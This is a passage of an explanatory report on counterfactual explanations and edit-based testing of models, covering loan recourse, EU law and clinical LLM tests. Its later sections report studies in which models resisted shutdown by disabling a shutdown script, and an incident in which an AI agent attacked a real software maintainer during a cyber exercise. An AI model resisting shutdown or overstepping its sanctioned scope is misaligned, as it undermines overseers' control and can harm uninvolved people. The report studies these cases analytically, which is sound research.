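Another test is to alter the original input very slightly and repeat the search. A gradient search can get stuck at a poor counterfactual, and starting from a slightly different point may lead it to a better one. If the second search finds a counterfactual much closer to the original input than the first did, the first result was not the closest one available.

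Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest model owner can manipulate a counterfactual search to hide discrimination. They trained neural networks to be accurate and to make the search return equally distant counterfactuals for two groups, so that an auditor comparing the groups would see no discrimination. They also trained the networks so that a particular small nudge to one group's inputs would lead to much closer counterfactuals, which would let the owner secretly offer that group easier routes. In their illustration, the nudge changes a male loan applicant's age by half a year.

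The effect was largest for Wachter and colleagues' method on a dataset about crime in US communities, where the favourable output was a prediction of low violent crime. The average distance to that output was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others. After the nudge, the distance for the others fell to 1.8. The nudge totalled only 0.8 standard deviations across 99 features, and the model was almost as accurate as a normal one (80.9% against 81.2%).

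Across four search methods and two datasets, the nudge made counterfactuals 1.8 to 20 times closer. The manipulation wasn't always fully hidden. With DiCE on the crime data, the distances before the nudge were 49.6 and 42.6, a gap an auditor might notice. The experiment shows that such manipulation is possible, but it isn't evidence that any real lender has tried it.

Slack and colleagues tested three defences:

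- Adding random noise to the starting point of the search cut the advantage from 20 times to 1.2 times, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Starting from the average favourable case barely helped, leaving an advantage of 16.9 times.
- Letting the search change fewer features made the manipulation ineffective.
- Using a model with a quarter of the parameters weakened it substantially, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

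The second defence amounts to locking features, which is risky in an audit. For small models, an exact solver is a better option because it can't get stuck in this way. For larger models, an auditor can use several search methods without announcing them in advance. Slack and colleagues trained their networks against a known method, and it is unclear how well the trick would work against a different one.

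### A checklist

When a counterfactual fails a test, the search may have done a poor job, or the counterfactual may accurately show how the model behaves. "Claim two more pets" is bad advice for an applicant, but if the model approves people because of their pets, the developer needs to know.

| Check | Sign of a fault in the search | Sign of a real fact about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the exact answer, after any rounding | The output doesn't flip | The output flips, however odd the input |
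| Undo each change separately | The output stays flipped, so that change was unnecessary | Every change is needed |
| Compare the answer with real cases | A realistic answer was available nearby | An exact search finds no realistic answer nearby |
| Ask an expert what the output should be | The search used impossible values, so there is no right output | The expert would keep the original output, so the model is wrong |
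| Change the seed, starting point or method | A closer answer turns up | Different answers turn up at similar distances |
| Try retrained or equally accurate models | The answer fails, but going slightly further would have worked | The other models disagree with this one even well past its boundary |

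## Changing a cause in the world versus changing an entry in the input

A counterfactual explanation can pass all of those checks and still be bad advice. The checks test how a model responds to a changed form, but an applicant has to earn more to report a higher income, and a pay rise usually changes other entries too.

Suppose the refused applicant's savings depend partly on income:

savings = 0.5 × income + *u*

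Here *u* stands for everything else that affects savings, such as rent and spending habits. The applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 5, so *u* is −15. The missed payment stays on file in every row below.

| Change | Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5 | 3 | Refuse |
| Type 45 in the income box | 45 | 5 | 3.5 | Refuse |
| Earn 45 | 45 | 7.5 | 4 | Approve |
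| Type 50 in the income box | 50 | 5 | 4 | Approve |

Changing the income entry to 45 while holding the other entries fixed shows how the scoring rule responds to that entry. Earning £45,000 is an intervention on a cause in the world, so it also changes the effects of that cause. The extra £5,000 of income adds £2,500 to savings, and the two increases together are just enough for approval.

An auditor who wants to know how much weight the lender puts on income needs the fixed-savings answer. That answer doesn't help an applicant decide whether to take on extra shifts, because reaching its target of 50 would require twice the necessary pay rise.

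### The three-step calculation

To work out what earning 45 would do for this particular applicant, we need a structural causal model of the applicant's finances as well as the scoring rule. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a three-step method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his colleagues, who named the steps abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the background conditions. With an income of 40, savings would be 20 if *u* were zero. They are actually 5, so *u* = 5 − 20 = −15.
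2. Intervene. Set income to 45 and leave the equation for savings as it is.
3. Recompute. Savings become 0.5 × 45 − 15 = 7.5, and the score becomes 4.5 − 2 + 1.5 = 4.

The first step keeps the calculation about this applicant. If *u* is close to zero for most people, a typical person who earns 45 has savings of 22.5 and would score 7 with one missed payment. But this applicant has unusually low savings for their income, and a pay rise wouldn't remove the reasons for that.

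By contrast, an intervention on savings, such as a £5,000 gift from a relative, raises savings to 10 but leaves income at 40, because savings don't affect income in this model.

The calculation shows only what *would have* happened if the applicant had been earning 45. Anyone who uses it as advice is assuming that the equations and *u* will stay the same. If the applicant's rent goes up by £1,000 in the meantime, savings will reach only 6.5, the score will be 3.8 and the lender will refuse again.

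### Recourse through minimal interventions

Algorithmic recourse is the process of reversing an unfavourable decision by an algorithm, and the actions that a person would need to take to do so. A nearest-input search identifies only the destination, so Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the cheapest set of interventions, *A*, instead:

minimise cost(*A*), subject to the model giving the foil for *x*(*A*).

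*x*(*A*) is the person's full set of features after the three-step calculation. The search also excludes actions the person can't take, and it can exclude unrealistic results.

One of Karimi and colleagues' examples shows that ignoring a change's effects can make advice fail, as well as make it too demanding. A team wants a higher yield from its rice paddy, and a counterfactual explanation recommends a higher altitude. If temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, moving uphill might not change the predicted yield. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on the features changed in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to produce the recommended input only if those features don't affect any others. They also prove that when acting on the explanation would work, the least demanding intervention is never more demanding than doing so.

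In the earlier search example, the median absolute deviation was £10,000 for savings and £8,000 for income, so adding £5,000 to savings gives a distance of 0.5. Taking the effects of a pay rise into account halves the distance for the income route, from 1.25 to 0.625, but the savings route is still shorter. If the deviation for savings were £4,000, that route's distance would be 1.25 and the pay rise would be the better advice.

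Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit data, where they assumed a causal graph and estimated its equations by linear regression. For a 32-year-old man asking for $1,938 over 24 months, the usual search recommended waiting six years. Their method recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. They calculated that this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people, the usual recommendations took 39% more effort on average for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. Nobody in the experiment followed the advice, so these savings are calculations that depend on the assumed graph and on a measure of effort that treats years of waiting and dollars of credit as comparable.

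With the causal approach, a search can also lock features more sensibly. Karimi and colleagues distinguish features that can't change, such as race, from features that a person can't change directly but that may change as an effect of something else. For example, a person can't directly change their credit score, but paying off a debt may raise it. A search that locks the score at its current value would miss that effect.

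The result also depends on whether an action replaces the normal causes of a feature or adds to them. Suppose the applicant's income rises to 44 and a relative gives £1,000. The pay rise brings savings to 7 and the gift brings them to 8, so the score is 4.4 − 2 + 1.6 = 4. But if a program models the gift as "set savings to 6", it removes the link between income and savings, and the score is only 3.6. Karimi and colleagues recommend deciding which kind of intervention fits each feature before running the search.

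### When the causal model is uncertain

The three-step calculation requires knowing the causal graph, meaning which variables affect which, and the equations. The equations must let one recover each person's background conditions from the observed features, and there must be no hidden common causes. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that researchers can learn a causal model from data if they assume there are no hidden common causes, but that this assumption can be unrealistic.

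Suppose rich parents help their children both to get well-paid jobs and to save. Applicants with higher incomes would then tend to have more savings, even if a pay rise had no effect on anyone's savings. A regression might still produce the coefficient of 0.5, and the applicant who relied on it and earned 45 would score 3.5 and be refused.

Rough knowledge of how income affects savings can still support useful advice. If each extra £1 of income adds between 20p and 80p to savings, an income of £47,200 guarantees approval across the whole range. If the effect might be zero but can't be negative, £50,000, the answer calculated with savings held fixed, still guarantees approval. It no longer does if the pay rise could reduce savings. For example, if the better job is in an expensive city and every extra £1 of income lowers savings by 10p, an income of £50,000 gives a score of 3.8, which is too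 low for approval.

When several causal graphs are plausible, the lender can run the calculation on each and look for an action that works in all of them. Adding £5,000 to savings is such an action, provided the applicant can do it without losing income. If there is no such action, the lender can offer a probability of success, or a range. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a method for calculating bounds on an action's expected effect.

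### Necessity and sufficiency scores

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, estimate such probabilities from past decisions. Their system, LEWIS, needs a causal graph but not the equations or anyone's background conditions. It calculates three scores for a change in a feature. For a clean payment record compared with one missed payment, they are:

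- The necessity score is the probability that an approved applicant with a clean record would have been refused with a missed payment.
- The sufficiency score is the probability that a refused applicant with a missed payment would have been approved with a clean record.
- The necessity and sufficiency score is the probability that an applicant would be approved with a clean record *and* refused with a missed payment.

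Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants with clean records and 30% of those with a missed payment. If the two groups are otherwise alike and a missed payment never helps anyone, then out of every 100 applicants, 30 would be approved either way, 20 would be refused either way, and the other 50 would be approved only with a clean record.

With a missed payment, 70 of the 100 applicants would be refused, but 50 of those 70 would be approved if their records were clean, so the sufficiency score is 50/70, or about 71%. With clean records, 80 would be approved, but 50 of those 80 would be refused if they had missed a payment, so the necessity score is 50/80, or about 63%. The combined score is 50%.

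The assumption that a missed payment never helps is called monotonicity. Without it, the data give only a range for each score, because up to 20 of the 100 applicants could be people whom the lender would approve only if they had missed a payment. The sufficiency score could be anywhere from 71% to 100%, and the necessity score from 63% to 88%. Monotonicity is easy to accept here, but less so for a feature like the purpose of the loan, whose values have no natural order. For such features, LEWIS infers an order from the model's outputs.

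The two groups also usually differ in other ways. If older applicants miss fewer payments and are more likely to be approved for other reasons, comparing 80% with 30% exaggerates the effect of the payment record. If age is the only such factor, LEWIS can correct for it by comparing approval rates within each age group. For the sufficiency score, it then averages the results, weighting each age group by the number of people in it with a missed payment. LEWIS uses the graph to determine which factors to correct for, so a wrong graph can lead to a wrong score.

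In one of Galhotra and colleagues' examples, Maeve would have had a 28% chance of approval if her loan had been for furniture. The lender's model need not be random, because the 28% can reflect information about Maeve that LEWIS lacks. For the applicant with three entries and a known scoring rule, the chance that a clean record would have led to approval is 100%, as long as nothing else on the form changes.

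These scores can also detect the influence of something that isn't an input to the algorithm, which editing the inputs can't do. Galhotra and colleagues mention a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of a shop's website that set prices by how close customers lived to competitors' stores. The algorithm didn't use income, so an auditor who edited every input would never have edited income. But people who lived further from those stores tended to have lower incomes. The scores could capture income's influence if income affects where people live and the graph includes that link.

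LEWIS provides recourse by searching for the least demanding action whose sufficiency score is above a chosen threshold, such as 90%. At that threshold, one in ten people who follow the advice might still be refused, so the lender ought to tell applicants what the threshold is.

### Changing the prediction without improving the outcome

Both of these methods predict how an action in the world would change the model's output, not whether it would improve the real outcome. The effects on the output and the outcome can differ when a feature and the outcome share a cause, as in the lost-job example, or when the feature is an effect of the outcome, as a symptom is of a disease.

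Suppose a care home uses a model to predict each visitor's risk of having flu, and admits anyone whose risk is below 10%. Out of 1,000 visitors, 100 have a fever, and 60 of them have flu. Of the other 900, 45 have flu. The model therefore predicts a risk of 60% for visitors with a fever and 5% for everyone else. A visitor with a fever can get in by taking paracetamol, which lowers their temperature but leaves them just as likely to have flu. A search for the easiest intervention would recommend it, even if the causal model behind the search were entirely correct.

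The advice would also stop working if enough people followed it. If all 100 feverish visitors took paracetamol, 105 of the 1,000 visitors with normal temperatures would have flu. A model retrained on that data would predict a 10.5% risk for all of them, and the care home would turn everyone away.

*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) argues that recourse should therefore recommend only actions that improve both the prediction and the real outcome. One way to approximate this is to allow interventions only on causes of the outcome. For the care home, that would rule out paracetamol but allow vaccination a few weeks before the visit. Both conditions matter, because getting vaccinated would not help a visitor get in if the model ignored vaccination.

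For a loan, the outcome is repayment, and a real pay rise probably makes it more likely. Borrowing £5,000 from a friend on the day of the application would raise the savings entry as much as saving the money would, but it would leave the applicant with another debt. To exclude advice that could be followed this way, the lender needs a causal model of repayment as well as one of the entries on the form. The repayment model is harder to get because the lender never observes whether refused applicants would have repaid.

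This restriction is only appropriate for advice, since a developer would want to know how easily visitors could fool the care home's model.

### Hidden assumptions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, whose warning about unchecked power came up earlier, criticise counterfactual explanations together with the "principal reasons" that US law requires lenders to give when they refuse credit. Both kinds of explanation highlight a few features and leave out the rest. According to Barocas and colleagues, their usefulness depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook:

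- The changes in features correspond clearly to actions that people can take.
- The distribution of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale.
- The features matter only for the decision in question.
- The model is stable over time, is monotonic and has only two possible outcomes.

Any of these can fail in the loan example. The applicant can't raise their income by 5 directly. They might change jobs, but if the lender also counts years with the current employer, that number would fall to zero. The statistical spread of savings is a poor measure of how hard it is for a particular person to save. Cashing in a pension would raise the savings entry but would be a bad idea for other reasons. And if the lender marked down very high savings as a sign of fraud, an applicant who saved more than the recommended amount could lose the approval.

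Researchers have addressed some of these problems. Causal recourse deals with the first assumption by searching over actions and tracing their effects. Karimi and colleagues recognise that finding a better-paid job changes several features at once, but they leave such actions to future work. Applicants can say how hard each change would be for them, so the method doesn't have to take a common scale from the training data. The methods in the previous section whose counterfactuals remain valid after retraining help with stability.

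The third assumption is the hardest to fix, because a lender doesn't know what else is going on in an applicant's life. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here. Explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy, but to give someone suitable advice, the lender would have to collect much more information about them and make more choices on their behalf. Causal recourse makes this worse in one respect, since it requires knowing how each applicant's circumstances affect one another. Offering several options and letting the applicant choose is less intrusive, but then the applicant has to work out the side effects of each one.

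A more basic reply is that explanations have purposes other than giving advice. If the lender recorded a missed payment by mistake, the applicant needs to know that this entry changed the decision so they can challenge it. That requires a true model-level counterfactual, but none of the assumptions about actions. Applicants may still read the explanation as advice, however.

### What European law requires

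EU law currently focuses on helping people challenge decisions. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

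The Court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". This right applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

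The Court then came close to endorsing counterfactuals. In paragraph 62, it said that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have led to a different result. The Court offered this as an option and didn't make it a general requirement. This seems to be a model-level claim, since it concerns the data the company took into account. "With no missed payment on file, you would have been approved" would fit it well, and so might a short table of contrastive examples. The Court didn't say how many variations to report or how to choose them, and it didn't require advice on how to get a better result next time.

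A company can't avoid explaining itself just by claiming that the information is a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. The Court held that EU law rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access in such cases.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, this right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated,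 so it could help someone whose loan officer relied on a score. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't mention counterfactuals.

As of December 2026, this right exists in law but has no practical effect. No amendment has postponed Article 86, which began to apply on the Act's general application date, 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so nobody has to provide the explanations. The Commission explained this consequence when the delay was still a proposal, in slides included in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

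Even then, the Act will generally cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after that date. A person refused a loan by an older model may therefore have to rely on the GDPR for longer.

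## Using edited inputs to find faults in a model

A refused applicant or a court usually wants to know about one decision. Developers can use the same kinds of edit to find faults in the model, then change the model and run the edits again.

### From a failure to a fix

The work goes round a loop:

1. Collect inputs on which the model went wrong.
2. Write down at least two hypotheses about the cause.
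3. Write edits on which the hypotheses predict different outputs, plus control edits.
4. Run the original and every edit enough times to tell an effect from random variation.
5. Fix the suspected fault.
6. Test the changed model on new inputs.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the company whose language model labels complaint emails "escalate" or "do not escalate" finds 40 emails that contain a legal threat but that the model did not escalate. In most of them the threat is polite and comes in the last paragraph, so the model may be missing late threats or ignoring polite ones. Moving the threat to the top and making it rude would probably get the emails escalated, but both hypotheses predict that, so the test would not distinguish between them. The developer has to make the two changes separately. The results below are invented and assume ten runs of each version of each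 email.

| Version | Prediction if late threats are the problem | Prediction if polite threats are the problem | Runs escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | No change | No change | 15% |
| Polite threat moved to the top | Escalate | No change | 75% |
| Threat made rude, left at the end | No change | Escalate | 20% |
| Unimportant sentence moved to the top (control) | No change | No change | 16% |

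Position looks like the main cause. The 15% in the first row also matters, since staff chose these emails because the model had failed on them. When a model samples its answers, some failures in any such collection happen by chance and will disappear on a rerun. A developer who skipped the unedited reruns would wrongly credit the edit with fixing them.

Suppose the developer now adds a line to the prompt telling the model to read the last paragraph carefully, and the model escalates 90% of the 40 emails. That figure overstates how well the fix works, because the developer wrote it after seeing those emails. On a fresh set, the model might catch threats in the last paragraph but still miss most of those in the middle, which would mean the hypothesis was too narrow. The fresh set should also include emails without threats, because a model that escalated every email would get a perfect score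 on the emails that contain them.

### Letting a search suggest the hypothesis

In the email example, the developer noticed the pattern by reading the failures. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) introduced a method, MiCE, that automates part of that work. Given a text classifier, an input and a foil, MiCE rewrites a small part of the input so that the classifier outputs the foil. In this report's terms, these edits are counterfactual explanations.

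MiCE uses a second language model, the editor, and works in two stages. In the first stage, MiCE blanks out the words to which the classifier's score for a label is most sensitive, puts the label in front of the text, and trains the editor to fill in the blanks. This teaches the editor which words tend to go with which label.

The second stage puts the foil in front of the text instead. MiCE blanks out some of the words, the editor generates 15 ways to fill them in, and the classifier scores each result. MiCE uses a binary search between 0% and 55% to look for the smallest share of blanks that flips the output. If no edit has flipped the output by the end of a round, MiCE keeps the three most promising texts and edits them again, for up to three rounds.

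Ross and colleagues tried this on three classifiers built on RoBERTa-large, using the second most probable label as the foil.

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Edits that produced the foil | Average size of edit, relative to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.9% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Topic of newsgroup posts | 85.3% | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 84% | 91.5% | 33.1% |

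Training the editor mainly made the edits smaller. Without this training, the search still flipped the classifier's prediction for 99.5% of the film reviews, but the average edit grew to 36% of the text. On 76 reviews that people had also edited, MiCE's edits were slightly larger than the human ones (17.9% against 14.9%), but covered only about 30% of the words that people changed. Some difference is expected, because the human edits were meant to change the correct label, while MiCE's were meant to change the classifier's output.

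One of the reading questions shows how an edit can help diagnose a single mistake. In the story, George takes his friend Mark up in a small plane and does tricks. After they land, Mark thanks him in a shaky voice for "those two trips", saying they were his first and his last. The question is how often Mark went up in the plane, and the classifier chose "twice" instead of the correct answer, "only once". MiCE corrected the prediction by changing "trips" to "tricks" and removing most of the joke at the end. Ross and colleagues suggest that a developer might then investigate whether the classifier handles non-literal language poorly.

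That hypothesis is reasonable, but the edit also fits others. For example, the classifier may just look for a number near the word "trips". A developer could test between these two hypotheses with a story in which Mark says, without joking, that his brother has been on two trips. A classifier that only has trouble with jokes should get this right, while one that matches numbers to nearby words should still answer "twice".

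Patterns across many edits are stronger evidence than a single edit. When Ross and colleagues read some of the edits to film reviews, they noticed that MiCE had flipped one glowing review to negative by changing only "7/10" to "4/10". To see whether this was typical, they took 902 reviews with very small edits (about 5% of the text) and looked for words that MiCE removed or inserted unusually often. When the foil was "positive", MiCE removed "4/10" more disproportionately than any other word. When the foil was "negative", the most disproportionately removed word was "10/10", followed by "8/10" and "7/10". The classifier seemed to have learned to predict sentiment from the score, often without using the rest of the review. Researchers call this kind of shortcut a dataset artefact, because it works on the dataset but isn't the skill the task is meant to teach.

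The editor learned from the same reviews as the classifier, so it will tend to propose ratings whether or not the classifier depends on them heavily. A direct test would be to change only the rating in many reviews and count how often the classifier's prediction changes.

Ross and colleagues warn that trying to fix the fault by adding the edited reviews to the training data, with the foil as their label, could reinforce the artefact. The glowing review with "4/10" at the end is still a glowing review, so labelling it "negative" would train the classifier to rely on the rating even more. The counterfactually augmented reviews described earlier avoid this problem because their human editors changed the opinion each review expressed.

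MiCE is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per film review on the hardware of the time, and it needs access to the classifier's gradients. Polyjuice, another system from 2021, generates varied edits without aiming at a particular output. Since then, researchers have increasingly prompted large language models to write the edits, as in the 2023 work on restaurant reviews. This requires no specially trained editor, and it also lets researchers ask the model under test to write its own edits.

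### Testing clinical answers with two kinds of edit

*Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, September 2026) used edited medical questions to look for faults in six language models. It gave the models 150 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of US medical licensing exams. The foil for each question was the first answer option that differed from the model's answer. The model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the foil correct, and then answer the changed question. The counterfactual was valid if the model now chose the foil and the change was plausible and small.

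In one question, the correct heparin dose for a 50 kg patient is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units, and the foil is 3,000 units. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, correctly changed the patient's weight to 100 kg, which gives 3,000 units. In another case, GPT-4o mini tried to change the diagnostic finding for a man with an inflamed bowel by changing the patient's sex to female. The edit was plausible, but the answer stayed the same.

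Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In 57% of the failures, the answer didn't change. In 26%, the model changed too much of the case, and in 15%, it more or less restated the foil without changing any clinical facts.

For the second test, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues put a sentence opening such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of each question. They used six versions, covering men and women described as white, Black or Hispanic, and compared each answer with the answer to the original question. The answers differed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

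| Model | Accuracy | Valid counterfactuals | Answer-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% | 16.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% | 30.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% | 48.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% | 59.3% |

The six rates in the last column should average 20.3%, because every model had the same number of comparisons, but they average 36%. The column may count something other than individual comparisons, so it is safest to use it only for ranking the models.

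DeepSeek's results are the best evidence for the paper's main point, that a model can be good at answering questions but bad at finding a small change that would alter the answer. But the counterfactual scores are probably too harsh. Some foils can't be reached by any small, realistic change. For example, another option in the heparin question was 30 units, which would be correct for a patient who weighed 1 kg. A model could also write a good edit and then answer the new question wrongly, which would count against it as much as a bad edit would.

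The demographic result is much weaker than it looks, because the test had no control edit. The models sampled their answers at a setting that lets them vary between runs, and Deb Purkayastha and colleagues compared each answer with a single baseline answer. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, two runs on the same question will disagree 18% of the time, which is nearly as high as the 20.3% attributed to the prefixes.

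The prefixes also added more than race and sex. If a question didn't open with a description of the patient in the expected form, the code set the age to 45 and left the rest of the text unchanged. One question described the same patient as a 45-year-old white man and a 25-year-old woman in a single garbled sentence. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the prefixes as a stress test rather than a clean intervention. Comparing the prefixes with each other over many runs would have been more informative. All six contain the same age and clumsy grammar, so a consistent difference between "white male" and "Black male" would have to come from the stated race.

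An automated judge also flagged 3,128 possible stereotypes in the models' explanations, but no clinician checked them. The judge was GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the six models under test. The flags could reasonably help decide which explanations a clinician should read first.

### Why some models resisted being shut down

With agents, the edited input is often an instruction, and the output is a series of actions. A well-known example is a study by Palisade Research, which investigates dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the study the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far.

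Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave thirteen models maths problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it got round the shutdown and answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

The models may have resisted shutdown because nobody had told them to allow it. The researchers tested this by adding instructions of increasing strength. A request to comply reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task left resistance at 67%. Its resistance fell to 2% when it was told that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

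Models also resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which the developer writes, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a short investigation from 2025, used a similar environment to look for the cause. It counted a model as compliant only if the model ran the command on its next turn, which was a stricter definition than Palisade's. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 7% of 1,000 runs with no instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the user's message told it to comply. In the remaining runs, it looked through the files or tried to disable the shutdown script, for example. Its written reasoning in these cases was about finishing the task, or at least saving its work.

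The researchers then told Gemini that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else. Compliance rose to 100% of 1,000 runs and stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs. All three models also always complied when the shutdown request came after they had submitted their answers.

These results are good evidence, but a perfect score doesn't mean that the true rate of resistance is zero. If a model resisted 0.3% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs. The new wording also did more than set the priorities. It included an instruction to keep running the command, because Gemini had sometimes treated stopping altogether as the way to comply. Those runs counted as failures under the strict definition, so some of the rise from 84% to 100%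 may come from explaining *how* to comply.

A participant in a one-week project organised by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated the comparison in Palisade's environment. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs.

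### Ambiguity, or a goal that instructions can override?

Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that the models were confused about which instruction took priority and had no strong drive to survive. Some readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that a model may well work out that avoiding shutdown helps it finish its task, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. On this view, the new wording suppresses the behaviour without removing the reasoning behind it.

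| Edit | Unclear priorities | A task goal that yields to clear instructions | A strong drive to survive | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that shutdown comes first | Comply | Comply | Resist | Comply |
| Add that the model will be wiped and replaced | Comply | Comply | Resist more | Comply |
| Request shutdown only after the task | Comply | Comply | Resist | Comply |

The three edits are strong evidence against a strong survival drive in these models, but they can't settle the dispute in the comments because the first two explanations predict the same outputs. "Ambiguity" also seems to slightly overstate how unclear Palisade's prompts were. An instruction to allow shutdown even if the task is unfinished makes it fairly clear that shutdown takes priority, but o4-mini still resisted.

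Google DeepMind's researchers replied that the situation was stranger than it looks to a human reader. They argued that because the maths was trivial and the shutdown message was dramatic, a model could easily take the message for part of a puzzle, as someone might in an escape room. They used a language model to classify Gemini's reasoning in the runs where it had been told to comply but didn't. In 89% of those runs, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This supports a fourth explanation, though the evidence relies on Gemini's own account of its behaviour.

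In an earlier version of Palisade's experiment, however, resistance to shutdown increased when a warning said that the model would never run again. Google DeepMind's similar warning had no effect, but it came with much clearer instructions. A weak preference for survival would fit both results, and Google DeepMind's researchers accept that their tests don't rule it out.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far to generalise. A researcher on the Google DeepMind side said he would be much less worried if a line in the prompt could reliably put human control above every other goal. His critic replied that such lines cover only the bad behaviour someone thought to mention. Another commenter suggested a better test, in which a model gets its goal through training instead of instructions and is then checked for resistance to shutdown. With no competing instruction in the prompt, unclear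 wording would be a much less plausible explanation for any resistance. Google DeepMind's researchers expected stronger resistance in that case.

Thorstad adds that most of the trouble after clarification came from one model, Grok 4. This fairly summarizes the results he reports, but o4-mini's 23.4% shows that putting the instruction in the system prompt could cause trouble for other models. He also cites Google DeepMind's result as a reason to expect clearer instructions to help, but Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, the model for which the question is most pressing.

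### When an edit has no effect

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered a more serious failure while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model attacked a real software maintainer unconnected to the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

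During the exercise, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. One hypothesis is that the model would have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with edits.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of the work so far with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and added statements that the maintainer was a real person, unconnected with the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access produced the results of its actions, so nobody could be harmed. In separate runs, they gave the model the same edited summary and asked it directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether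 it would hurt anyone.

The edits changed Mythos 5's answers but not whether it attacked. With about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With 16 edits supplying relevant facts, it still attacked in every run observed. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

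The null result counts against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked the information, but it leaves several possibilities open:

- **The model may not have believed the edits.** Its answers to direct questions show that it could use the new information, but they came from different runs, and it may have drawn a different conclusion while working on the task. The edits also added facts to a summary that the model had written under the opposite assumption. In at least one run, it noticed contradictory statements in the summary and reasoned about them. This is like setting missed payments to zero on a loan form while leaving the low credit rating in place.
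- **It may never have considered the question.** Järviniemi and colleagues looked for any mention of harm to real people or systems in the reasoning of models that attacked. Depending on the model, they found it in only 11% to 57% of runs.
- **It may have accepted the edits and attacked anyway.**
- **The edits may have had an effect too small to see.** The attack rate was already at its ceiling, so the edits could have made the model more hesitant without stopping it in any run. The loan decision hid small changes in the score in the same way.
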